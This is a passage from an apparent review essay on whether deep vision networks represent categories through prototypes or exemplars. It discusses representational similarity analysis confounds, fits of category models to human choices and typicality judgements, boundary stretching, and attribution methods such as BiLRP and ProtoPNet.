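Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, showed how the choice of images can produce a match between systems that work differently. They began with two artificial systems, one that compares points by distance and one that compares them by angle. The two systems' tables of similarities were highly correlated when the points formed clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), but the correlation was low when the clusters were around (1, 1) and (8, 8). The cluster centres are 9.9 units apart in both cases, but in the second they lie in the same direction from the origin, so the angle between them is zero. Someone who tested only the first set of points might conclude that the systems used the same measure.

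Dujmović and colleagues then trained two versions of VGG-16, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One learned from normal photographs. The other learned from photographs in which the location of a single pixel indicated the category. The researchers chose the ten locations so that the distances between them closely followed the distances between categories in the normal network. The second network learned to rely on the pixel alone, classifying perfectly when it was present and near chance when it was absent. Yet on images with the pixel, its RDM matched the normal network's almost as well as two normal networks' RDMs match each other. Other arrangements of the pixel locations produced much weaker matches.

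The same manipulation worked with brain recordings. The researchers added a small white patch to 3,200 images from eight categories that other researchers had shown to macaques. A network that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' IT cortex as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the original images did.

In these experiments, the researchers designed the giveaway pixels to match the target RDM, which is unlikely to happen by accident. In their last experiment, they used a more plausible arrangement, placing the pixels by hand without consulting brain data. The placement followed a hierarchy of six categories, with animate categories closer to one another than to inanimate ones, and faces closer to faces than to bodies. Networks trained with these pixels matched human IT cortex as well as normally trained networks did, and better than networks trained with randomly placed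 pixels.

Any feature that follows the category hierarchy, such as texture, colour or background, could therefore produce a match. This is a serious problem for testing prototypes, because distances to category centroids usually follow the hierarchy too. A network may represent giraffes and camels as far from lorries because of their shape, or because photographs show them on dry, open ground. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged that their experiments didn't show whether such confounds explain published results. They also defended a narrower use of RSA, in which researchers compare a system with RDMs derived from explicit hypotheses. Testing a network against a distance code is one such use, but the hypotheses still have to predict different RDMs for the images used.

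### Controls for labels, confounds and noise

Partial correlation can remove the contribution of category labels. Suppose a network's RDM correlates at 0.60 with the prototype RDM and at 0.70 with the label RDM, and those two correlate at 0.80 with each other. The partial correlation between the network and the prototypes, with labels held constant, is

(0.60 − 0.70 × 0.80) / √[(1 − 0.70²)(1 − 0.80²)] = 0.09.

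Almost all of the apparent support for prototypes came from their overlap with the labels. A simpler control is to analyse only pairs from different categories, which are all equally dissimilar by label, and test whether the prototypes predict which categories are closer together.

Partial correlation can remove only the confounds that researchers have identified and measured. Computer-generated shapes like Cutzu and Edelman's animals avoid much of this difficulty because the experimenter controls how they vary. With photographs, researchers can choose images in which the suspected causes vary independently. A mug shaped like a cow, for example, looks like an animal but isn't one. *Recent advances in understanding object recognition in the human brain* describes a study that separated appearance from animacy in this way. Networks represented whether something was an animal more than whether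 it looked like one, and a late part of the human visual pathway did the opposite. This difference would be hard to see in an ordinary set of photographs, where the things that look like animals usually are animals.

Noise makes measured distances too large. If two categories have the same true centroid and each of 4,096 activations has a within-category variance of 1, the averages of 16 images per category will typically be about 22.6 units apart. Cross-validated distances remove this bias. The researcher splits the images into two independent halves, calculates the difference between the two category averages in each half, and takes the dot product of the two difference vectors. Chance differences in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so the result averages zero when the true centroids coincide. Cross-validation is most useful when categories differ in variability or number of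 images, because the bias then differs between pairs and can change their order.

Researchers should also check whether a result based on correlation distance holds for Euclidean distance. Correlation distance, which is common in RSA, removes each vector's mean and overall strength before comparing patterns, so two images that barely activate a layer can appear far apart. Under a distance code, removing the strength may also discard information about how close an image is to the prototypes.

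### Comparisons with human similarity judgements

With photographs, researchers often use human judgements as the standard of comparison. In *Deep Vision Models Follow Shepard's Universal Law of Generalization*, Carstensen, Favila and Frankland compared 24 vision models with people on six sets of 120 images, including animals, fruits and furniture. Ten people had rated the similarity of each pair of images. The researchers used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into maps, then compared distances on these maps with cosine distances in each model's final hidden layer.

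The model distances explained about 87% of the variance in the human distances, compared with 8% for pixel differences. But Carstensen and colleagues had first sorted the pairs into 100 bins by model distance and averaged each bin. Averaging removes most of the disagreement about individual pairs, so the 87% describes the overall trend, not how well a model predicts whether people find a particular giraffe more like a camel or a horse.

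The models also consistently underestimated the similarity of very similar pairs. Two photographs of giraffes, for example, may be further apart in a model than in people's judgements. An estimate of typicality based on distance to a giraffe centroid could be affected by this error, because it depends on small differences between members of one category.

Correlating whole RDMs can also hide agreement. A person who attends mostly to lightness and a model that gives more weight to grain size could produce quite different RDMs, even if they rank the rocks identically on both dimensions. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, therefore compared the dimensions separately. They used 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs). Vision-language models, which take in images and text, rated the similarity of each pair from 1 to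 9. For CLIP and ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, the researchers measured distances between activation vectors. They made an eight-dimensional map for each model, then rotated and rescaled it to fit the human dimensions. The table gives the correlations for four of the dimensions and the average over all eight.

| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue | Average of eight |
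|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

A model with a low value for hue may still have the information. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's map ten dimensions instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The extra dimensions also made the map easier to fit, but the size of the increase suggests that the smaller map left out much of the information about hue.

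The vision-language models' advantage is hard to attribute to how they represent each image. They received both images at once, so their ratings may reflect a comparison made after encoding, whereas CLIP and ResNet-50 processed each image separately. The CLIP and ResNet-50 results are more relevant to a distance code. They show that distances between activation vectors partly match human perception, as Edelman's theory requires, but the comparison doesn't use reference points.

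The training task also affects which similarities a network learns. In *Categories vs Semantic Features*, Suresh, Huang and colleagues trained two AlexNets on 330,000 images from 86 categories. One learned to give the category label, and the other to list the semantic features of that kind of object. The two networks developed very different geometries. The feature-trained network agreed better with people's judgements of similarity between images, and better predicted their choices when they compared three items at a time.

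When a network is trained on category labels, calling a giraffe a lorry counts as just as wrong as calling it a camel. Training on lists of features gives related categories similar targets. Suresh and colleagues concluded that human similarity judgements reflect semantic features more than classification. Part of the feature-trained network's advantage probably came directly from its targets, which already encoded which categories are alike. For a prototype account, this means that a network can have a clear centre for every category even if the distances between centres don't resemble human similarity judgements.

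### Stretching near category boundaries

People find it easier to tell two similar stimuli apart when they belong to different categories. Psychologists call this categorical perception. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, argue that efficient training produces the same effect in networks, because a layer should be most sensitive to changes in an image where those changes most affect its category. For two categories, they measure how much the changes matter by

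F = P(1 − P)g²,

where P is the probability that the image belongs to the first category and g is how quickly the log odds, ln[P/(1 − P)], change along the most informative direction.

If g is constant, F is largest at the boundary, where P is 0.5 and P(1 − P) is 0.25, compared with 0.0475 where P is 0.95. Distances grow with the square root of sensitivity, so a layer that matched F exactly would spread images at the boundary about 2.3 times as far apart as images where P is 0.95. If one category varies more than the other, the peak usually moves slightly into the more varied category. The derivation assumes a wide layer with little noise, and exact matching is optimal only under certain constraints.

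To test the prediction, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a small network on handwritten digits and made a series of 31 images that gradually changed a 4 into a 9. After training, the last hidden layer was most sensitive near the point where the network's answer switched. The cosine distances between neighbouring images followed almost the same curve as the sensitivity. In earlier experiments, they found similar stretching near category boundaries in convolutional networks, including some that classified cats and dogs.

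Stretching also changes distances to prototypes. Suppose two categories have prototypes at 0 and 10 on a line, with the boundary at 5, and training triples all distances between 4 and 6. Before training, an image at 4 is 2 units from an image at 6 and 4 units from its own prototype. After training, it is 6 units from the other image and still 4 from its prototype, so the order of the two distances has reversed. An RDM based on prototype distances in the original images could therefore fit the trained layer poorly, even if that layer used a distance code.

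Stretching doesn't always come from learning categories. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) examines similar warping in language models where numbers gain a digit, and distinguishes the effects of category learning from those of the input's format. In a series of images that gradually changes a 4 into a 9, the gap at the top of the 4 has to close somewhere, which could produce a jump even without category learning. Measuring the same series in the network before training, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal did, helps separate the two effects.

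A distance code can also look like the stretching that category learning produces near a boundary. In the earlier example with three prototypes, the code placed images at 2 and 4 further apart than images at 4 and 6. Stretching would predict the same order without any prototypes, because the boundary between A and B, at 2.5, lies between 2 and 4. A more finely spaced series of images could distinguish the two explanations. On a line, a distance code predicts equal distances between neighbouring images except where a prototype lies between them, while stretching predicts distances that increase gradually towards the boundary.

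## Do prototype models built on network features predict human judgements?

Similarity ratings show how people compare pairs of images, but prototype and exemplar models were built to explain how people use categories. Researchers can test these models on photographs by representing each photograph as a network's activation vector. They place prototypes or stored examples in the same vector space, then check which model best predicts the labels people choose or the category members they find typical.

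### Three models in one space

Each model gives an image with activation vector **x** a similarity S to every category. A choice rule turns the similarities into probabilities:

P(category *c*) = S_c^γ / (S₁^γ + S₂^γ + …).

The exponent γ controls how decisive the choices are. If an image's similarities to "bird" and "plane" are 0.37 and 0.14, the probability of "bird" is 73% when γ is 1 and 95% when γ is 3. The models differ in how they calculate S:

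- **Prototype model:** S_c = exp[−Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − pₖ)²], where **p** is the category's centroid and the weights wₖ say how much each dimension counts.
- **Exemplar model:** S_c = Σ exp[−β Σₖ wₖ(xₖ − eₖ)²], where the outer sum covers every stored example **e** of the category. A larger β gives more influence to the closest examples.
- **Mixture model:** S_c is a sum of the same kind over *K* learned centres. One centre gives a prototype model, and one centre per training image gives an exemplar model.

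Researchers usually fit the weights and γ to people's answers. The fitted space is therefore the network's space with some dimensions stretched and others shrunk to better match those answers.

### Birds and planes

In *Modeling Human Categorization of Natural Images Using Deep Feature Representations*, Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2017) analysed 302,778 human decisions about whether a small photograph showed a bird or a plane. The selection of 2,037 photographs from CIFAR-10 favoured images that were hard to classify. The activations came from an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, and the table gives results for its top layer.

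| Model | Parameters fitted to people | Log-likelihood | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype, all dimensions equal | 1 | −173,412 | 0.63 |
| The network's own probabilities | 1 | −168,152 | 0.67 |
| Exemplar, all dimensions equal | 2 | −162,430 | 0.71 |
| Prototype, separate weights for each category | About 2,000 | −160,278 | 0.70 |
| Prototype, learned boundary | About 1,000 | −160,062 | 0.70 |
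| Exemplar, weighted dimensions | About 1,000 | −156,442 | 0.73 |

The log-likelihood is higher (closer to zero) when a model gives higher probabilities to the answers people chose. Because people are inconsistent, the correlation can reach only about 0.77.

The weighted exemplar model predicted people's answers best, but only slightly. It assigned a geometric mean probability of 59.6% to the answers people gave, compared with 58.9% for the best prototype model and 50% for guessing (calculated from the log-likelihoods). That prototype model learned the boundary between birds and planes directly, which makes it an ordinary linear classifier fitted to people's answers. The version that kept its prototypes at the category averages did almost as well.

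The gap was wider between the simplest models, at 58.5% for exemplars and 56.4% for prototypes. Exemplars therefore predicted human judgements better in the network's original space, but prototypes did nearly as well once a thousand or more fitted weights had reshaped it.

### Ten categories

Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Capturing human categorization of natural images at scale*, extended the comparison to all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. About 2,570 people made 511,400 choices among the ten labels, roughly 50 per image. The researchers tried four sets of features: two from image classifiers, AlexNet and the more accurate DenseNet; a hand-designed summary of edge directions; and one from BiGAN, a network trained without labels.

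A prototype model did best with each set of features, and the paper concluded that prototypes outperform exemplars. The journal version, *Capturing human categorization of natural images by combining deep networks and cognitive models* (Battleday, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020), added raw pixels and concluded more cautiously that the two kinds of model perform comparably. In both versions, the features mattered more than the category model. Models using either classifier's features predicted people's judgements well, while those using the other features predicted them poorly.

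The category models were most useful for images on which people disagreed. With DenseNet's features, the best prototype model identified people's second most common answer 2 percentage points more often than the exemplar model and 3 points more often than the network's own output. But the most flexible prototype model weighted each feature separately for each category. With DenseNet's 456 features, it needed 4,560 weights, ten times as many as the exemplar model had. Battleday and colleagues left out equally flexible exemplar models because those models would have needed too much computation.

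The scoring may also have favoured flexible models. The researchers fitted each model five times, leaving out a different fifth of the images each time. They then averaged the five sets of weights and scored the result on all the images, so every image used for scoring had also helped set the weights. Adding a standard penalty for extra parameters changed the results little, but scoring each fitted model only on the images left out of its fit would be a cleaner test.

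### Why did the verdict change?

Battleday and colleagues attribute the success of prototype models partly to the number of dimensions. They simulated categories made of one or two bell-shaped clusters and varied the number of dimensions and training examples. For complex categories in a few dimensions, exemplar models came to outperform prototype models as the number of examples grew. In many dimensions, the two kinds of model did equally well given enough examples. We would expect this if a flat boundary can separate almost any arrangement of a few clusters in many dimensions, as it can in a wide network layer.

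It also helps explain why exemplar models have done well with some natural categories. *Automatic Adaptation to Concept Complexity and Subjective Natural Concepts* (2025) describes how researchers successfully extended them to types of rock. Those studies used spaces built from people's similarity judgements, which had far fewer dimensions than a typical network layer.

But the number of dimensions can't explain why exemplar models did better in 2017 and prototype models did better in 2019, because both studies used the top layer of an AlexNet with 82% accuracy and about 1,000 activations. The images and the task differed, though. The 2017 study concentrated on ambiguous birds and planes, where an irregular boundary would matter most. The 2019 study used ten categories and many easy images, and everyone gave the same answer for about a third of its images.

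The mathematics also makes a clear win for prototypes hard to interpret. The average squared distance from **x** to a category's stored examples equals

‖**x** − **p**‖² + V,

where V is the examples' average squared distance from their centroid **p**. When β is very small, all the examples have nearly equal influence, so the exemplar model depends on **x** almost entirely through its distance to the centroid. A large γ then makes its choices as decisive as before. An exemplar model can therefore closely imitate a prototype model with the same weights, apart from a fixed advantage for compact categories.

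So if the prototype model predicts judgements better, its weights may have been more flexible, or the exemplar model may have been harder to fit. The reason isn't that people follow a rule that exemplar models can't express. In the 2019 study, the weighted exemplar model failed to converge with the hand-designed features. The fitted value of β would be more informative than the ranking, since a very small value would mean that the exemplar model had in effect become a prototype model.

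The choice of stored examples probably put exemplar models at a disadvantage. The examples were photographs from the dataset, used in place of the birds and lorries that participants had seen during their lives. Two large samples of birds have similar averages even if no bird appears in both, so this substitution should harm a prototype model less than an exemplar model.

Battleday and colleagues acknowledge that classifier features may also favour prototype models because training arranges the features so that flat boundaries separate the categories. They point out that prototype models matched exemplar models on raw pixels and edge directions too, which such training had not shaped. But every model predicted human judgements poorly from those features, so the tie is weak evidence against this explanation.

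### Training the features and the categories together

Singh and colleagues trained networks from scratch instead of using features from networks that were already trained. They gave the networks different last layers, and the choice of layer made little difference to accuracy. They trained on CIFAR-10's correct labels and used the 500,000 human choices only afterwards, to measure how closely the networks' probabilities matched people's. They measured this with cross-entropy, which is lower for a better match. The table gives averages over ten training runs for two network designs.

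| Last layer | ResNet | All-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| One centre per category | 0.72 | 0.55 |
| Best number of centres in between | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| As many centres as training images | 0.74 | 0.57 |

For All-CNN, about 10 centres per category matched human judgements best, and about 25 gave the highest accuracy. This supports the idea of several prototypes within a category, but it doesn't test for a distance code.

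The advantage over the linear layer may come mostly from confidence. Suppose 60% of people call an image a dog and 40% call it a cat. A network that gives "dog" a probability of 99% and "cat" 1% has a cross-entropy of 1.85, while one that gives them 80% and 20% has a cross-entropy of 0.78, although both rank the labels in the same order. A linear layer and a layer with one centre per category can make almost the same decisions, so the drop from the linear layer's 0.78 to 0.55 probably comes from different features or less extreme probabilities after training, rather than from a new kind of decision rule. Rescaling each network's confidence to match people's before comparing them, as the earlier studies do with γ, would help distinguish between better features and less extreme probabilities.

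### Which member is most typical?

Typicality judgements can distinguish a prototype model from a linear one more easily than category labels can. When a model assigns an image to the nearer of two category prototypes, the squared length of the image's feature vector, ‖**x**‖², appears in both squared distances and cancels, so the rule is linear. That term usually remains when the model compares two birds with the same bird prototype, because their feature vectors usually differ in length. The prototype model then predicts that the bird closer to the average is more typical, whereas a linear model predicts that it is the bird further along the "bird" direction.

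Inbar and Golan (2025) used this difference in *From Pixels to Human Typicality Judgments*. They reanalysed an experiment in which about 30 people per category saw five images and picked the most and least typical. They kept the 785 categories for which all five images belonged to the named category. They took features from five vision transformers, which were an ImageNet classifier, DINOv2, CLIP, SLIP and SimCLR. For each set of features, they fitted a prototype, an exemplar and a linear model to other images of the same categories, which gave 15 combinations.

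To predict a person's two choices, they gave each possible pair a probability proportional to

exp(score of the most typical image − score of the least typical image).

Five images allow 20 such pairs, so guessing would be right 5% of the time. The best combination, a prototype model with the ImageNet classifier's features, was right 15.3% of the time, compared with a noise ceiling of 32.75%. No combination was significantly better than all the others. The linear models were the best at classifying images but not at predicting typicality.

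Inbar and Golan also simulated people whose choices followed each of the 15 models. Only the model that had generated the choices reached the noise ceiling, so the models make different predictions. If one of the 15 described people accurately, it should have stood out in the real data. The low scores suggest that none does. A narrow lead among inaccurate models is weak evidence for prototypes.

Other studies measured how well networks predict typicality without comparing category models. *Deep Neural Networks Predict Category Typicality Ratings for Images* (Lake, Zaremba and colleagues, 2015) found that networks' classification scores correlated with people's ratings. Those scores come from weighted sums, so the finding supports a linear account at least as well as a prototype account. *What is the doggest dog?* (Filus and Domańska, 2025) used three methods to find the most and least typical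 members of everyday categories according to 42 ImageNet networks. The networks, which included convolutional networks and vision transformers, agreed considerably with one another and largely with people.

In *How Well Do Deep Learning Models Capture Human Concepts?*, Vemuri, Shah and Varma (2024) found much weaker agreement. They averaged the activations for at least 20 pictures of each kind of item, such as robins, and measured the cosine similarity between that average and the centroid of the category. Across 27 categories, this similarity's average correlation with human typicality ranged from 0.015 to 0.146 for vision models trained on ImageNet. The best language model, which received only the items' names, reached 0.43.

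The results probably differ because the studies defined "typical" differently. Vemuri and colleagues used data from 250 people who had 30 seconds to list members of a category, and counted an item as more typical if more people listed it. This measures how easily the item's name comes to mind, which depends on much besides appearance. Their categories were also broader, and included birds, kitchen utensils and weather. A network's distances could predict how typical an item looks without predicting how many people would list it.

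### Prototypes that the learner has never seen

In 1968, Posner and Keele taught people to sort patterns of nine dots. Each pattern was a distorted version of one of three prototypes, which participants didn't see during training. Afterwards, they classified the prototypes about as well as the patterns they had studied. This result, called the prototype effect, was early evidence that people extract an average from examples.

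In *Replicating Posner & Keele (1968) with Standard Convolutional Neural Networks*, Van Maldegem, van de Ven and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with AlexNet, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, all pretrained on ImageNet. They trained each network on four distorted patterns per category until it classified all of them correctly in two consecutive passes, and repeated this for 20 different sets of three categories.

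All three networks did significantly worse on the unseen prototypes than on the trained patterns, so none matched the human results. AlexNet and DenseNet-121 classified the prototypes more accurately than new distortions, which may indicate a weak bias toward prototypes. ResNet-18 did no better on the prototypes than on mildly distorted new patterns.

The comparison between old patterns and prototypes is not entirely fair because the networks couldn't forget the old patterns. They had trained until they made no mistakes on them, and their weights then stayed fixed. People can forget individual patterns, which would bring their accuracy on old patterns closer to their accuracy on prototypes. The comparison between prototypes and new distortions is fairer because the learner has seen neither.

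Even a strong prototype effect wouldn't show that a learner stores prototypes. Suppose an exemplar model has stored four examples, at (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and similarity is e raised to minus the squared distance. The total similarity to the stored examples is 1.47 for the unseen centre, 1.29 for each stored example, and 1.19 for a new item at (0.7, 0.7). The centre scores highest because it is fairly close to all four examples. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) similarly shows that, over the course of learning, pure exemplar models can mimic a learner that begins with abstractions.

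### Extending a new word

Word-learning experiments offer another test because researchers know exactly which examples the learner has seen. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalyses experiments in which 520 adults learned invented words. On each trial, they saw one or three examples, such as three Dalmatians, and selected other pictures that the word could name. Vera measured each picture's cosine distance from the centroid of the examples using eight trained vision models, an untrained ResNet-50 and raw pixels.

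Among pictures from the same broad domain, such as animals, people were less likely to extend the word to pictures further from the centroid. This held when distance was measured in the features of any of the eight trained models, but also in those of the untrained network, which showed a stronger association than two of the trained models. When Vera allowed the effect of distance to vary between pictures, the effect was clearly different from zero for only five of the eight trained models.

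Distance to the centroid did not account for how the choice of examples changed people's answers. After seeing three examples of one narrow kind, such as Dalmatians, adults extended the word to only 1.1% of the pictures showing very different members of the domain. After seeing three varied examples, such as three different animals, they extended it to 77.5%. Yet in DINOv2-small, the average distance of these pictures from the centroid fell only from 0.892 to 0.845.

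Vera also tried distances to the individual examples. The average distance to the examples fitted people's choices better than distance to the centroid for six of the ten representations, and distance to the nearest example did so for two. Neither measure explained the effect of varied examples.

The result for average distance gives little support to exemplar models over prototype models. With vectors of length 1, average cosine distance to a set of examples ranks new pictures in exactly the same order as cosine distance to the centroid of those examples. The two measures differ only when we compare one set of examples with another. Distance to the nearest example distinguishes the two theories better, and it fitted worse than distance to the centroid for seven of the eight trained models. But this was a limited test of exemplar theory, because it used at most three examples and didn't weight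 them exponentially by similarity.

A prototype with an adjustable spread might do better. In DINOv2-small, the three examples were 0.24 apart on average when they were of one narrow kind and 0.86 apart when they were varied. A learner could use that difference to decide how far from the centroid the word applies, but Vera didn't fit such a model.

People also consider a category's spread when they teach it. In *What Makes a Good Example?*, 24 adults chose pictures to teach someone about invented species whose members varied between two extremes. They most often chose the midpoint when allowed one picture and the two extremes when allowed two. A rule of selecting pictures that together represent the whole category predicted their choices better than a rule of selecting the most typical ones. People evidently teach more about a category than its centre, but the examples they teach with need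 not be the reference points they use to recognise it.

### What a good fit shows about the network

In the CIFAR-10 studies, AlexNet and DenseNet classified images using a last layer that computes weighted sums of its input features. Prototype models fitted to those features still predicted people's choices well. This shows that the features can support a prototype rule for predicting human choices, but not that the networks use one to classify images. The prototype models also predicted people's choices better than the networks' own outputs did, which suggests that people's choices differ from the networks'.

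Part of the fit also comes from tuning the models on human data. With only γ fitted to people, the plain prototype model did worse than the network's own output in both the 2017 and 2019 studies. The weights that improved it change the network's space to resemble people's, but the network itself never applies them. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examines the general problem that flexible fitting can make the wrong model fit behaviour best.

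Researchers could learn about the network by fitting the same category models to its answers instead of people's. Using activations from a middle layer, they could test which model best predicts the network's final "bird" score across new images of birds. Simulating answers, as Inbar and Golan did, would show whether this test can distinguish the models. If a prototype model predicted the scores best, moving the activations towards the fitted prototypes would test whether later layers depend on those prototypes.

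## What can feature attribution show about distances to prototypes?

A photograph may lie close to a network's giraffe centroid because of the animal's neck, its spots or the dry grass behind it, and the distance alone doesn't show which. Researchers can use feature attribution to help find out by dividing the distance among the pixels or regions of the image. Attribution works for any single number calculated from an image, not just for a class score.

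### Why a typical image gets a blank map

Suppose an image has the activation vector **x**, and D = ‖**x** − **p**‖² is its squared distance to a prototype **p**. The simplest attribution method uses the gradient, which is how quickly D changes as each pixel changes. For pixel uᵢ it is

∂D/∂uᵢ = 2 Σₖ (xₖ − pₖ) ∂xₖ/∂uᵢ.

The last factor measures how strongly the pixel affects activation *k*. The formula multiplies it by xₖ − pₖ, the gap between the image and the prototype in that activation. If the image is exactly at the prototype, every gap is zero and the map is blank. Few images lie exactly on a centroid, but the map generally gets fainter as an image approaches it, so the map is least informative for the most typical giraffe images. Cosine similarity has the same weakness, because its gradient is zero when the image and prototype vectors point the same way.

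The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which make almost no difference at the prototype, as at the bottom of a valley. To find out which features brought the image there, we have to compare it with an image away from the prototype. Integrated gradients, a method that Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from such a baseline, for example a black or blurred picture, and gradually changes it into the real image. It averages each pixel's gradient along the way and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change. The scores add up to the difference between the image's D and the baseline's.

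For example, suppose a network has two input pixels and its activations equal the pixel values. The baseline is (0, 0), and the image and the prototype are both at (3, 4). D falls from 25 to 0 along the path, and the gradient at the image is zero. The average gradient along the path is (−3, −4), so the pixels' scores are −3 × 3 = −9 and −4 × 4 = −16. The scores add up to −25, the full change in D.

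The result depends on the baseline. With a baseline of (3, 0), the first pixel would get no credit, because its value would be the same in the baseline and the input. A black baseline likewise gives no credit to the black parts of a zebra, so a map is worth comparing with one made from a different baseline.

### Attributing the difference between two distances

Asking why an image is closer to one prototype than to another also avoids the blank map. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019), in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks*, studied this question for k-means clustering. They rewrote the clustering rule as a small neural network with one unit for each rival centroid **q**. The unit computes

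‖**x** − **q**‖² − ‖**x** − **p**‖².

A second layer takes a softened minimum over these units, so the closest competing clusters affect the result most. The method then traces the result back to the pixels, going through the original network if the clusters were in that network's activations.

As in the comparison of distance rules with linear ones, each unit's output is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to the activations is 2(**p** − **q**) everywhere, including at the prototype, so the explanation is attribution along one direction. If the rival in the two-pixel example is at (0, 4), that direction is (6, 0). All the attribution then goes to the first pixel, although the second did more to bring the image close to **p**. Similarly, the spots might explain why an image is closer to "giraffe" than to "camel", and the legs why it is closer to "giraffe"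 than to "lorry".

A linear classifier with the same weights would produce an identical map. Such maps can therefore show what separates two prototypes, but they can't help determine whether a network uses distances.

In *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022) apply a similar contrast to models trained without labels. Their method, COCOA, subtracts an image's average cosine similarity to 1,500 random images from its average similarity to a chosen set, such as 100 pictures from one class. They prove that this difference is also a weighted sum once the image's vector has length 1. To test the attribution maps, they blurred the highest-scoring pixels first and tracked the probability that a linear classifier gave to the class. A smaller area under the resulting probability curve is better. On SimCLR, with integrated gradients, the area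 was 0.119 for COCOA and 0.147 without the random images. The test probably favours COCOA, because a classifier's probability is also a contrast between classes.

### Crediting pairs of regions

A centroid is an average, so it may not correspond to any picture in which the matching neck or spots could be marked. Comparing two actual images avoids this problem. Their similarity depends on both images, so the method has to attribute it to pairs of regions, such as the neck in one and the neck in the other.

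Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, developed a method called BiLRP that does this for the dot product of two activation vectors. For each activation, it works backwards through the network, dividing the value at every layer according to how much each input contributed. This gives region *i* of the first image a score rᵢₘ for activation *m*, and region *j* of the second image a score r′ⱼₘ. The credit for the pair is

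Rᵢⱼ = Σₘ rᵢₘr′ⱼₘ.

Suppose one picture of a giraffe has activations (3, 1) and another has (2, 2), and in both the neck produces the first activation and the legs produce the second. The dot product is 8, of which the necks contribute 3 × 2 = 6 and the legs contribute 1 × 2 = 2. Pairing the neck in one picture with the legs in the other contributes nothing.

Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to VGG-16. For one pair of pictures, each showing a large animal, the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of the first picture. Their most informative result came from matching a face to the most similar one in a dataset and comparing the maps from two layers. In the last layer before the classifier, the similarity came mainly from the eyes or nose, while in a middle layer it came from more of the face. This suggested that the last layer had lost much of the information that distinguishes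 people. To check, they trained linear classifiers to identify 605 people from each layer's activations. Accuracy was 62% for the middle layer and 19% for the last. For another set of 61 people, the accuracies were 92% and 75%. The maps showed only one pair of pictures per dataset, but the classifiers' results confirmed the prediction based on them.

BiLRP explains dot products, but a squared distance also includes the squared lengths of the two vectors. If a camel doesn't activate the units for spots, a giraffe's spots add to the distance between the two animals' vectors without affecting their dot product. Applying BiLRP to the squared lengths as well would include such differences. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) also explains dot products when it applies BiLRP to models trained without labels.

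The same problem arises with models such as CLIP, which compare an image with a caption. CLIP can classify a picture by comparing it with one caption per class, so each caption's vector serves as a kind of prototype. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) explains that integrated gradients is unsuitable here because the similarity comes from interactions between the two inputs, not from the features of either one alone. It instead uses Möller and colleagues' generalization of the method, which scores every pair of a word and an image patch.

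Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, proposed FIxLIP, a method that doesn't need gradients. It hides many random combinations of patches and words, records CLIP's similarity score each time, and fits a formula with a term for each patch, each word and each pair. To test it, they joined four photographs into one picture and measured how much of the credit for each word went to the right photograph. Random maps score 0.25. Grad-ECLIP, which scores patches and words separately, fell from 0.68 when the caption named one object to 0.28 when it named four. FIxLIP scored 0.83 with one object and 0.86 with four.

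Möller and colleagues' method scored even higher with four objects, at 0.92, but was worse at identifying which patches and words could be removed without lowering the similarity. The test also assumes that CLIP uses only the lemon to match the word "lemon". If CLIP used the neighbouring photographs as context, an accurate map would score lower. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) extends this kind of test to newer models, including SigLIP-2 and MetaCLIP-2.

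### Networks that decide by prototypes

The methods so far explain distances that researchers chose to measure. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) instead built the comparison with prototypes into the network. Their ProtoPNet classifies a bird by comparing patches of the photograph with stored examples of heads, wings and other parts.

The network's first layers are those of an ordinary image classifier and produce a 7 × 7 grid of activation vectors, one for each patch of the image. The network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, and it measures the squared distance from each prototype to all 49 vectors. It converts these distances to similarities and keeps only the highest similarity for each prototype. The score for a species is a weighted sum of these similarities. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head matched a prototype of that species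 with a similarity of 6.50 and the wing matched another with 4.39. With weights of 1, the two would add 10.89 to the species' score.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the layers and prototypes so that every image has a patch close to some prototype of its own species and no patch close to those of other species. The second replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training image of its species, so that the prototype can be displayed as a picture. The third adjusts the final weights, which start at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. This stage pushes the negative weights towards zero, because Chen and colleagues wanted to avoid decisions of the form "this is a woodpecker because it doesn't look like a sparrow".

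As a result, each species' score depends mostly on its own ten prototypes. ProtoPNet therefore uses multiple prototypes within a category but makes little use of the pattern of similarities across categories, which Edelman's Chorus relies on.

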